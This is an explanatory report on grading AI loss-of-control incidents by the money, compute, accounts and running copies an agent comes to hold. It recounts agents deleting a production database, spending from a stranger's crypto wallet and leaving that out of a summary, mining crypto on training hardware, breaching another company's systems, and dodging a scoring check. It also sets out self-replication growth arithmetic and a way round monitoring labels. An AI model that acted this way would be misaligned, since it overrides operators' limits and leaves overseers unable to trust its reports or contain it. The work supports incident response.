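# Grading AI loss-of-control incidents by the resources the system acquires

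## What it means to grade an incident by the resources an AI system holds

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, use logins, spend money and call outside services. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for and that break the limits their operators set. One way to grade the severity of such an incident is to count the money, computing power, accounts and running copies of itself that the agent came to control, and to assign a higher grade the more it controls.

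Two agents show what such a count picks up and what it misses. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to its cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, as relayed in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Bookings and recent registrations were lost, and some rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. A three-month-old backup survived, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, and Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Neither account suggests that the agent gained any money, servers or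 logins.

The other agent is hypothetical. Suppose that, partway through an ordinary task, it opens an account with a server-rental company, pays the rent from a cryptocurrency wallet it filled by doing odd jobs online, and starts copies of itself on the rented machines. Nobody loses any data or money, and the operator doesn't know any of this has happened.

Real incidents have only partly reached this point. The closest case occurred on 26 June 2026, when an OpenAI model was assigned to update a trading application and deploy contracts on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. The model had no funded wallet. After failing to get test tokens by the usual routes, it checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens, and paid its fees from that stranger's account, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet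 to deploy contracts*. The tokens had no real monetary value.

Whether the PocketOS agent or the server-renting agent is the more severe case depends on whether severity means harm done or harm made possible. The PocketOS agent has done more harm, because the server-renting agent has harmed nobody. But the server-renting agent makes more harm possible, because it can keep running after its operator shuts down the original and can pay for whatever it does next, while the PocketOS deletion was over in nine seconds and had no way to grow. An insurer settling a claim needs to know the harm done. An engineer deciding whether to wake the whole security team at 3 a.m. also needs some idea of what could still happen.

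Reporting laws tend to focus on the harm done. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", which *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. That wording arguably excludes the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches do count, but its guidance is not binding. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in essentially the same way, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no breakout had clearly met that definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers persistence as well as harm. It uses "deviation" for events that cause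 some harm or inconvenience but fall short, in severity and persistence, of an economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. The PocketOS deletion would presumably count as a deviation.

The clearest case for looking at the harm an incident makes possible comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If they are right, it may be too late to respond by the time an investigator sees damage.

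### Loss of control, sanctioned use and the four resources

Loss of control, in the strict sense, means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, limit or stop it. A United Nations scientific panel used nearly the same words in September 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly defines it as the point where an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert what the system does, and describes that state as hypothetical.

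Everyday usage is much looser. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents per day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, a figure that also appears in the Hindustan Times. The Centre clearly does not mean that eleven systems a day permanently escape human control. To avoid confusion, it helps to reserve "loss of control" for the situation and to call an episode of misbehaviour a "control incident". People can remain entirely in charge after a control incident. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Crane asked the agent to explain its behaviour and got an answer.

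An AI system's use of a resource is sanctioned only if the operator has allowed it for the task at hand. ROME, an experimental agent from a lab associated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, ran on graphics processors that its developers had set aside for its training. It used some of that capacity to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. That use was unsanctioned, but an inventory of machines would not have revealed it because the developers had supplied the hardware.

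The resources a system holds, then, are whatever it can direct outside sanctioned use at a given moment. They come in four kinds:

- **Money**: any balance the system can spend, whether in a bank account, on a card or in a cryptocurrency wallet.
- **Compute**: processors the system can run programs on, including rented machines and machines it has broken into.
- **Accounts**: logins, keys and other credentials that let the system act on somebody's service.
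- **Running copies**: instances of a model that are executing and can act.

A running copy is different from a stored file of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A stolen weights file does nothing until a person or an agent loads it onto suitable hardware. Finding the file in the wrong place is still worrying, because the weights are most of what is needed to run a new copy.

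### Capability, resources and harm

People who discuss loss-of-control incidents often fail to distinguish what a system can do, what resources it holds and what damage it has done. The evidence for each is different.

Testers can measure an AI system's capability before anything has gone wrong. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. These findings concern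 what agents could do if they tried. They are not evidence that a rogue deployment existed, and a model capable of starting one may hold no resources.

An AI system can hold resources without being very skilled. Anyone who knew a public recovery phrase could use the Sepolia wallet, so the spending from it is little evidence of the model's capability. A system can also cause harm without holding resources. In the PocketOS incident, a clumsy command and an access token with broad permissions were enough. The agent's own explanation, which Jacobs quotes, was that it had guessed a deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked.

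The three do reinforce one another. A capable agent can acquire more resources, and an agent with more compute can run more copies of itself and get more done. But graders need evidence for that link, because a high test score alone doesn't show that a system holds many resources.

An agent's conduct is also separate from the resources it holds. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, and scores the agent's conduct in each for overreach (how far it knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). An agent could lie elaborately about a failed test while holding no resources, or take over a server without hiding it.

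### The October 2026 definition of a control incident

Grading incidents by resources also requires a rule for which events to grade, and an official one is now available. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the federal standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use "super intelligence", or SI, for the systems that most other writers call AI.

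NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit, so an operator need not have written a rule against accessing strangers' wallets for one to apply.

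An event can qualify without harming an outsider, since the agencies state that the actions "may or may not affect an external party". The hypothetical agent with its rented servers would therefore count, and on Crane's account the PocketOS deletion would too.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. That looks like a near-miss, although someone could argue that writing the scripts was already a significant action.

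Whether an event counts as a control incident depends largely on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Suppose a thief hides a line of text in a web page, and an agent reads it as a command and empties its owner's wallet. The agencies treat an action caused by this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as instructed, so they do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. If the agent empties the same wallet with no thief involved, the event is a control incident. The owner loses the same amount in both cases, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies' playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

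It is still sensible to grade incidents by whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, which is how the National Law Review frames the question in its legal reading. In the injection case, the thief ends up directing the money, so counting it among the AI system's holdings would be misleading. This distinction requires a grader to establish first who gave the order, which may take longer than counting the money.

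The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's network, but a control incident can happen without hacking. The document's examples include unauthorised movement of physical machinery, contact with outside parties and financial transactions. The last example puts money, at least, within the definition. Compute and running copies come up in the practices themselves, where the agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to any channel for copying a model's weights or running a model unmonitored.

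The agencies name the uninstructed actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems as examples of severity factors. They do not mention resources when discussing severity, though their examples leave room for other factors. They advise companies to establish severity scoring in advance and list "Incident Severity Scores" among areas for future work.

### From the 2023 tests to the incidents of 2026

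The idea of tracking what an agent acquires is older than any of these incidents. In 2023, ARC Evals, which has since become METR, released its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to the abilities to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. The worry is that an agent could get money, buy computing power with it and install copies of itself on the new machines, and those copies would then get more money. The report argues that once a system can do this, it becomes much harder to bound what it might do.

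ARC Evals broke the problem into twelve tasks and tested agents on those, rather than waiting to see whether an agent would complete the whole process. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes some of the tasks, such as writing a new language-model agent and writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest tasks. Anthropic used the same threat model with a slightly different emphasis, asking whether a model could make meaningful progress towards accumulating resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving without anyone intervening to stop it.

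All of this was about capability, meaning the resources a model might one day be able to get, and nobody had a real holding to count. ROME's developers described their agent's mining in a paper dated 31 December 2025, and from then on the examples came from real systems. The largest is the OpenAI and Hugging Face episode. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July 2026 OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, while no human directed the individual steps. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the same events in terms of resources. He told a conference in November that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". His wording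 is stronger than the panel's, and grading the incident by resources would require establishing how big that chunk was.

### What a count offers, and what it has to answer

Grading an incident by resources is appealing because an investigator can check a system's wallet balance or count its rented machines and running processes before anyone is harmed. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and a measure of resources could in principle provide one. No published scale seems to grade incidents by resources alone, so anyone who wants to do this has to build a method from definitions, tests and incident reports written for other purposes.

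An incident can be graded before the damage only if somebody is looking. OpenAI discovered the Sepolia case on 25 September, three months after it happened, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, and the model's final summary of its work had left out where the funds came from. In ROME's case, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service raised the alarm. A grader will have to get the numbers from logs, firewalls and payment records, because the agent's report may omit them.

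Even with perfect records, a count of what a system holds is useful as a grade only if someone sets the thresholds and shows that holdings predict harm. Someone has to decide where the grade changes between fifty dollars in a wallet, which is surely not an emergency, and fifty million, which surely is. Processors, logins and copies need thresholds too, and they aren't measured in dollars. PocketOS shows that a low count doesn't guarantee low harm, because an agent that acquired nothing wiped out months of a company's records. It is much harder to show whether a high count means that worse harm is coming.

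## Deciding which resources count and how to count them

An investigator who has just learned that an agent misbehaved tends to start with a messy inventory: some processes nobody recognises, a few keys, a wallet address, a cloud bill that looks too big. Much of this may have nothing to do with what the agent came to control. Four questions help to sort it, and they go in this order:

1. Was the resource outside what the operator had granted for the task?
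2. Could the system direct the resource, or only reach it?
3. Did anyone instruct the system to acquire it?
4. Does the system still hold it?

These questions are a working method rather than a published standard, and they follow from the definitions of resources held and of a control incident. An item doesn't count if it was within the grant, if the system could reach it but never held it, or if somebody ordered the acquisition. An item that the system held and then lost is still recorded, as a past figure.

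### Asking the four questions

The grant comes first because it may already be written down. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to state the task's scope and limits clearly in the agent's instructions, and to give the agent only the access it needs. An operator who followed that advice can give the grader a list to check against, but many operators have no such list. Most people who use agents at tech companies let the agent inherit all of their own permissions and act without asking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Such an agent can start a cluster of cloud machines in its user's name, but a user who only asked it to fix a typo has not agreed to that. Without a list, the grader has to work out what the operator would have agreed to, and honest graders may disagree.

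Starting with the grant also keeps some very large numbers out of the count. OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids (Crawley and Tanaka, *Ecology of AI Agents*, 2026). OpenAI launched those agents for that purpose, so they don't count as resources held.

An agent can reach a resource without being able to direct it. A password in a file that the agent had permission to open is within reach, but the agent directs the account only when it has what it needs to log in and make the account do something. The best evidence of this is a successful use, even a trivial one. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group of thieves that collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts. Once a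 request like that succeeds, the key counts. A key that the agent has read but never used is a borderline case. The cautious choice is to count it if the grader confirms that it was live, because the agent could have used it at any time.

METR (2026) gives an example of reach without control in an August post about its own security. In May, attackers probing METR's public systems incidentally touched a service with a bug that would have let them read unpublished evaluation data. METR found no sign that they had noticed the bug. The data was within their reach, but as far as the evidence shows, they never obtained it. Resources like this are worth recording as exposure, but adding them to the count would inflate almost every incident.

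Graders usually need longer to establish whether anyone instructed the acquisition. If an operator or an attacker told the agent to take something, that person holds it, and the agent was a tool. The question comes up often because people were behind many of the big thefts of AI access in 2026. In October an intruder at Railway, which hosts other firms' applications, ran up an estimated $740,000 on AI keys stolen from Railway's customers. Railway called its response a "contest of agent speed" and said it had evidence, which it didn't publish, that the intruder used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Agents may well have done much of the work. But unless it turns out that they acted on their own, the keys are a criminal's holdings, and a grader can use the case to estimate what keys are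 worth but not count it as a loss-of-control incident.

The grader also has to determine whether the system still has the resource. Revoking a key or switching off a machine removes the system's access only if there is no second way in, and intruders often leave one. The person who broke into a METR researcher's server in March 2026 added their own login key. Help Net Security reports that Google's investigators found other intruders had created backdoor accounts, one of them disguised as an internal billing tool. An agent could do the same. Before recording that the system holds nothing, the grader should look for every credential that appeared during the incident, including those that look routine.

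### Hard cases

If an agent diverts allotted compute to another purpose, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency on its training hardware, only the diverted part counts. The agent hasn't gained a machine, but the operator granted the hardware for a task, and the diverted part falls outside that grant. Suppose an agent has 64 processors for a training job and spends ten hours using 8 of them for something of its own. It held 8 processors and used 80 processor-hours. The other 56 processors don't count because they were doing what the operator wanted. In practice, it is hard to find out that 8 processors were diverted, because the bill is the same either way.

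A wallet that a human gave the agent raises a similar problem. Say a person puts $2,000 in a wallet so that an agent can book travel, and the agent spends $150 of it on a server for itself. It seems better to count the $150, which is now a server, and to note the remaining $1,850 as exposed. Counting the whole $2,000 because the agent was prepared to do this would imply that any agent with a company card holds the company's entire credit limit after one odd purchase. But if the agent moves the money to a new cryptocurrency wallet and only the agent has the keys, the full amount counts, because whoever has the keys controls the funds and the owner can no longer spend them or take them back.

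METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 produced a case that is small but hard to classify. According to 80,000 Hours, the model had to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account whose password the testers supplied. The account had run out of credits. Opus reasoned that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but that the scoring program checked only the output and not how the agent got there. It then searched online for somebody offering a free AI model and used that one. In this telling, it didn't break into anything or spend anyone's money.

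The free model was outside the grant, which covered one named model and one account, and nobody told Opus to find a substitute. The case therefore meets the criteria on grant and instruction. But Opus could direct the free model only by sending it questions and getting answers, as any visitor could, and it probably held nothing after the task ended. The case adds only a handful of model calls, priced at zero, to the count, so any grade based on resources would put it at or near the bottom.

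The agent's motive is more interesting than the amount it found. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours summary, argues that running short of credits is the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, since extra compute makes it more likely to finish the task and get approval. If he's right, Opus 4.6 showed a very small version of the behaviour that METR worries about, and a grader should record why the agent looked for resources as well as what it found.

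Agents deliberately released to fund themselves fit the scheme poorly. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, mention two early examples: Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, which lets agents with wallets reproduce and compete. The developer of such an agent wants it to earn and spend, so its money is inside the grant and doesn't count, however much it earns. That result feels wrong, because an agent that pays for its own servers around the world is hard to stop, whoever launched it.

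The best guide to whether a holding counts is probably what the developer can still do. Qu and colleagues describe several arrangements for the money. The developer can cut off the copies' funds if they all draw on one shared wallet, but not if each has its own. An intermediate arrangement works like a tax, with each copy keeping a private wallet and passing some of its surplus to one it shares with the developer. If the developer orders the agent to stop, the grant ends, and anything the agent keeps after that counts. But a developer who has disappeared can't end the grant, and there is no clear answer under the four questions. A grader could record those holdings separately and exclude them from the statistics on control incidents.

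### Units for money, compute and copies

Measuring an agent's money requires knowing both its balance and its daily income and spending. Judged by balance alone, an agent with $50,000 and no income looks a hundred times more important than one with $500 that clears $300 a day after costs, but the second can last indefinitely if nothing changes.

Compute also needs two measures. Accelerator-hours (hours of use of a graphics processor or similar chip) measure how much computing the system has used so far, and the number of machines it holds at once indicates how much it can do now. Graders should also record the type of chip, because an hour on a workstation card provides much less computing than an hour on the best data-centre hardware.

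The number of running copies should be the number of instances running at the same time, but it is hard to decide what counts as one instance. Crawley and Tanaka, who model how a population of rogue agents might grow, count active AI systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model. Copying a weights file or restarting a program adds to their total only if it produces another active system that can help to add more. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit when they act as one system.

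That rule suits their question, which is about growth. But it may understate an incident, because a controller with 300 subagents can do far more in the same time than a controller alone. A grader can avoid this by recording both numbers, for example "300 running copies in one coordinated system". Readers would need both to compare the case with one in which 30 agents worked independently.

### Counting accounts by what they can authorize

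The number of accounts is close to useless. Some thieves of AI access use what Google calls a "burn and rotate" strategy, creating and deleting short-lived service accounts one after another to get around limits on usage, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A tally would show dozens or hundreds of accounts when the thief only ever had access to one victim's cloud. (LLMjacking is the theft of access to AI models, usually by way of stolen cloud logins or keys, with the victim paying the bill.)

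A single account can also matter a great deal. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server behind a Google login. A flaw in the application silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. Attackers found it, asked one of the agents for its key to a model provider's service, and got it. Over three weeks they used the key to consume credits that METR valued at about $600,000. The attackers were human, the key gave access only to public models, and METR believes they saw no sensitive information.

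The $600,000 works out at nearly $29,000 a day from a single key. Few agents are likely to build up a cash balance that large. The theft didn't depend on METR having $600,000 in the account, either. The account held no money, because the model developer had granted the credits for free. Spending had no natural ceiling, and there was no way at the time to set a limit on a key of that kind. The key was worth the amount it could be used to spend per day, multiplied by the number of days before somebody noticed.

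An owner's normal bill is a poor guide to how much a thief can spend through the account. A three-person software firm in Mexico usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. A thief then ran up $82,314 on its account in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. A grader going by the usual bill would have called this a minor account. In a larger case, a thief supplying a black-market resale service made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars.

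Many keys are worth much less. After attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores developers' AI credentials, affected users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to a little over $1,000 (Global Security Mag, *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges*, 2026). The Railway intruder decrypted stored settings from around 100,000 customer workspaces and ran up $740,000, or about $7 per workspace, though many of those workspaces presumably held no AI key. Counting workspaces makes the Railway theft look 100,000 times bigger than the theft of METR's one key, even though the two were about the same size in dollars.

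Criminals seem to price accounts this way themselves. A private AI account fetches little on underground forums and a company account fetches real money, a Google adviser told journalists in Warsaw, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). So for each account, a grader would want to know:

- how much it can spend in a day, and whether anything caps that
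- whether it can create machines, other accounts or new keys
- what data it can read, change or delete
- who can revoke it, and how fast

Resources can matter for reasons other than spending power. The access token in the PocketOS case could delete a production database, and that authority has no obvious dollar value. An account that can create more accounts also deserves special attention, because revoking it may achieve nothing if it has already created others.

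List price is the sensible measure of spending, because what the victim ends up paying depends on the provider and doesn't change how much use the thief got out of the key. iTnews reports that after the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunds, OpenRouter enforced a no-refund policy, and OpenAI was reviewing claims case by case. METR had paid nothing for its credits. The victim's loss is a form of harm and should be recorded separately.

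The number of calls to a model is a poor measure of how much they cost. The thief who supplied the resale service ran up charges of close to $2 per call. The security firm Wiz watched attackers make about 2.5 million calls with two stolen keys, and put the likely cost at more than $100,000, or possibly as little as 4 cents per call.

### Peak, cumulative and current figures

All of these numbers change during an incident, so each needs to be labeled as current, peak or cumulative. Suppose an agent runs 5 machines for two days, then 40 machines for six hours, and is down to 3 when somebody finds it. The current figure is 3 machines and the peak is 40. The cumulative figure is 480 machine-hours, half from the first two days and half from the next six hours, plus whatever the last 3 machines have used.

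Whoever is trying to contain the agent needs the current figure, while someone working out what the agent could have finished (how many passwords it could have guessed, say) needs the cumulative one. The peak is the natural choice for the grade, since the question is how much the system came to control. An incident in which a system held 40 machines is just as serious if the system had dropped 37 of them before anyone looked. Cumulative figures are the most tempting to misuse, because they can only go up. An agent that rented one machine at a time and switched to a new one every day for a year would have a cumulative total of 365 machines, even though it never held more than one at once.

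### How double counting arises

An agent that earns money will probably spend it. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes using blockchains to give agents financial independence, describes an intended cycle in which an agent earns revenue and automatically spends part of it on rented compute, model credits and hiring other agents. A grader who counts the revenue, the machines it paid for and the copies running on those machines would count the same money three times.

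Cases involving thieves have longer chains. *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia, describes one that Google's incident responders investigated. A developer accidentally exposed an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The attacker used it to get into the company's Google Cloud environment, switched on AI services there, created a new service account with editing rights and exported its key. The attacker then searched the company's databases for more keys, applied for a larger quota of graphics processors and started several big machines. Most of these gains are successive stages of one resource, the ability to run AI workloads on a single company's bill, though an overeager grader might count a token, a service account, a batch of other keys, a quota, a set of machines and an AI system separately.

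To avoid double counting, a grader records each resource once, in its current form, and separately notes how the agent obtained it. If the agent has spent money on a server, the grader counts the server and not the money. A quota is permission to start machines, so only the unused part is counted alongside the machines already running. Model credits bought with a stolen key are listed under accounts, and the compute figure excludes the provider's chips because the agent never directed them.

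Machines and copies are harder to count because both exist at once. An incident with ten copies on ten machines shouldn't be graded as worse than ten copies just because it also involved the machines, since copies need machines to run on. The safest course is to list the four kinds of resource separately and never add them up.

### Break-even, runway and growth

Simple arithmetic can then show whether an agent is making or losing money. Each copy earns r per day and costs c per day to run, and starting a new copy costs k. A copy breaks even on its daily costs when r = c. Qu and colleagues write the same condition with expected revenue on one side and a longer list of costs on the other: model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts are easy to leave out, and for an unreliable agent they could be a large part of the total.

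Below break-even, the agent draws down its balance. Its runway, the time until the money is gone, is the balance divided by the daily loss. Above break-even, it has a surplus. If it reinvests everything, N copies have N × (r − c) dollars a day to spend, which pays for N × (r − c)/k new copies. The number of copies therefore grows exponentially at a rate of (r − c)/k per day, with a fixed doubling time of ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by that rate.

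In an invented example, each copy of an agent earns $60 a day and costs $48 a day to run, or $2 an hour. A new copy costs $240 to set up. Each copy therefore makes a surplus of $12 a day. If the agent spends that surplus on new copies, their number grows by 12/240, or 5 per cent, a day and doubles about every 14 days. Ten copies become 10,000 in about 138 days.

If the income drops to $40 a day and everything else stays the same, each copy loses $8 a day. Ten copies together lose $80 a day, so if they start with a total of $4,000, they last 50 days.

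| Daily income per copy | Result for 10 copies | Doubling time | Time to reach 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $4,000 lasts 50 days | none | never |
| $44 | $4,000 lasts 100 days | none | never |
| $48 | break-even | none | never |
| $50 | growth of 0.8% a day | 83 days | 829 days |
| $54 | growth of 2.5% a day | 28 days | 276 days |
| $60 | growth of 5% a day | 14 days | 138 days |
| $72 | growth of 10% a day | 7 days | 69 days |

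The results are extremely sensitive to r because they depend on the gap between income and cost, which is small compared with either. Cutting income by a tenth, from $60 to $54, halves the growth rate. Cutting it by a fifth stops growth, and raising it by a fifth doubles the rate. An investigator would do well to estimate an unknown agent's income to within 20 per cent, and incomes within that range imply anything from no growth to 10,000 copies in ten weeks.

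Runway has the same weakness. If each copy earned $47 a day instead of $40, the $4,000 would last 400 days instead of 50. Runway also depends on what the agent decides to do. If it shut down nine of its ten copies, the last one could run on the $4,000 for 500 days, even if it still earned only $40 a day.

Grading by bank balance would also underrate an agent that reinvests everything, because it never holds much money. On day 138, the hypothetical agent's 10,000 copies are taking in $600,000 a day, but its wallet is almost empty.

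The limited public evidence suggests that $60 a day is too high. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. They also cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one cheap model, or $24 a day. Those earnings would slightly exceed that cost, but the two figures come from different systems, and the earnings figure rests on a LinkedIn post. In a test that 80,000 Hours described in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. Newer models may do better, but it would still be a mistake to assume that an agent found with a wallet is on the growth side of the table.

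### Which assumptions fail

The formulas treat income per copy as constant, but it would fall as the number of copies grows. Ten copies can each earn $60 a day writing blog posts, but ten thousand would compete for the same readers and need customers willing to pay $600,000 a day in total. Their income would also tend to disappear all at once. Qu and colleagues point out that most of today's agents with wallets depend on one source of money, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in a platform's policy can end that income.

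Income per copy could also rise with the number of copies. Crawley and Tanaka show that if agents work together to break into computers, and larger groups succeed more often, a small group can shrink while a large group of identical agents grows rapidly. They call their model a toy and don't offer it for precise predictions, but their result is a good reason not to extend a growth curve from ten copies to thousands in either direction.

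The other bad assumption is that nobody removes copies. If operators, hosts and police shut down a fraction m of copies each day, growth falls to (r − c)/k − m. For the invented agent at $60, losing 2 per cent a day lengthens the doubling time from 14 days to 23, and losing 5 per cent stops growth. Qu and colleagues similarly say the agent must start copies faster than others take them down, and Crawley and Tanaka's equation sets additions against losses. Real losses would probably rise as the population grew and drew attention, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending their model to include this.

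A copy of the invented agent needs 20 days of surplus to pay for one $240 replacement. If copies survive for less than 20 days on average, the population shrinks, even though each copy makes a profit every day it runs. David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defences from inside for METR, estimated that the company would catch a rogue model within a few days, or at most weeks, of it starting to do anything meaningful. His estimate is for a lab's own network, where somebody is watching, so copies on rented servers might last longer.

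An agent with a large balance can still be easy to remove. Qu and colleagues note that an agent tied to one host or account stops running when that host or account is shut down, however much money it holds. If that was the only copy, nobody controls the money any more, and the agent's resources should be counted as zero unless somebody restarts it.

The formulas fail in a different way when an agent runs on a stolen key. The victim pays the running costs, so the grader learns nothing from whether the agent breaks even. At METR's figure of $600,000 over three weeks, one key would have paid for almost 600 copies of the invented agent at $48 a day each, even if they earned nothing. Such an agent is limited by how long the key keeps working.

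### Which records supply the figures

If the grader knows a cryptocurrency address, the public ledger shows its balance and every payment. The hard part is finding addresses that the agent didn't mention. Banks, card issuers and freelance platforms have the records for other money, and they may want a legal request before they share them.

Spending on cloud services shows up in invoices and usage pages, but often too late or with gaps. METR missed three weeks of theft partly because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, and its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. Free credits make such spending even harder to notice because no bill arrives to alert anyone. According to Tom's Hardware, budget alerts on Google Cloud notify the customer when spending reaches a set amount, while quotas in Google's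 AI Studio limit the number of requests. A grader can therefore use an alert to establish when somebody could have known about the spending, and a quota to work out the most the account could have used.

For compute, the best source is the cloud provider's control-plane log, which records each request to create, change or delete a machine. Blumira, a security vendor, lists these operations among the events to log in its summary of advice from the NSA and its Australian counterpart. A grader can use these logs to count the machines held at once and calculate machine-hours. The logs don't reveal compute diverted on existing machines, because no new machine is created. To detect that, the grader needs records of which programs ran on the processors, which exist only if somebody was collecting them.

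Login records and permission settings show what an account did and what it could have done. Other logs can show what an intruder was looking for. For example, Railway's database logs recorded queries for settings with names matching AI providers' keys, which narrowed down what the intruder had taken.

Running copies are the hardest to count. An operator can list the processes on its own machines. A model provider can see requests arriving under a key, but a thousand requests might come from one busy copy or from a hundred idle ones. Copies on a server that the agent rented under a false name appear in neither place. Labels in the logs can also be wrong. Rein found it fairly simple to change a setting so that traffic was no longer labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which made monitoring much less likely. Anthropic fixed this within a day, but an agent that found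 the setting first would have been missing from the count.

Even complete logs can be unreliable. CISA warns in its guidance that records may arrive too late, omit key details or carry unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. Of these faults, wrong timestamps distort peak figures the most. If one server's clock is six hours off, two machines that ran one after the other can appear to have run at the same time, which doubles the peak. A range then reflects the evidence better than a single number. An incident report could give "12 to 40 copies" and note that the 12 comes from the process list and the 40 from the provider's request log.

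## Where to set thresholds for money earned, held or spent

If an agent holds $40,000 it shouldn't have, whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. The money would rent one processor for more than two years. It is four times the threshold at which a US bank must report a cash transaction, but tiny next to the losses legislators have in mind when they write about AI catastrophes.

Each of these comparisons suggests a way to choose a threshold. A grader could base it on how much the agent needs to keep running, what the sum would buy, a damage figure from a law or severity scale, or a reporting limit from banking. Running costs and purchasing power are the better guides because they help a grader judge what the agent can do next, while legislators and bank regulators chose their figures for other purposes.

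### Income, balance and spending

A threshold also has to specify whether it applies to money earned, held or spent. Three agents could each be linked to $30,000 in different ways. One earned it over a year by selling services online without its operator's knowledge. Another found it in a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and has no income. The third got stuck in a loop over a weekend and left its operator with a $30,000 cloud bill.

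The agent that sells services takes in about $82 a day. If a copy runs on one accelerator at $2 an hour, it costs $48 a day, so the agent can cover its running costs as long as it has customers. This income is evidence of independence, because even if freezing the agent's wallet takes away its savings, the next customer's payment starts a new balance.

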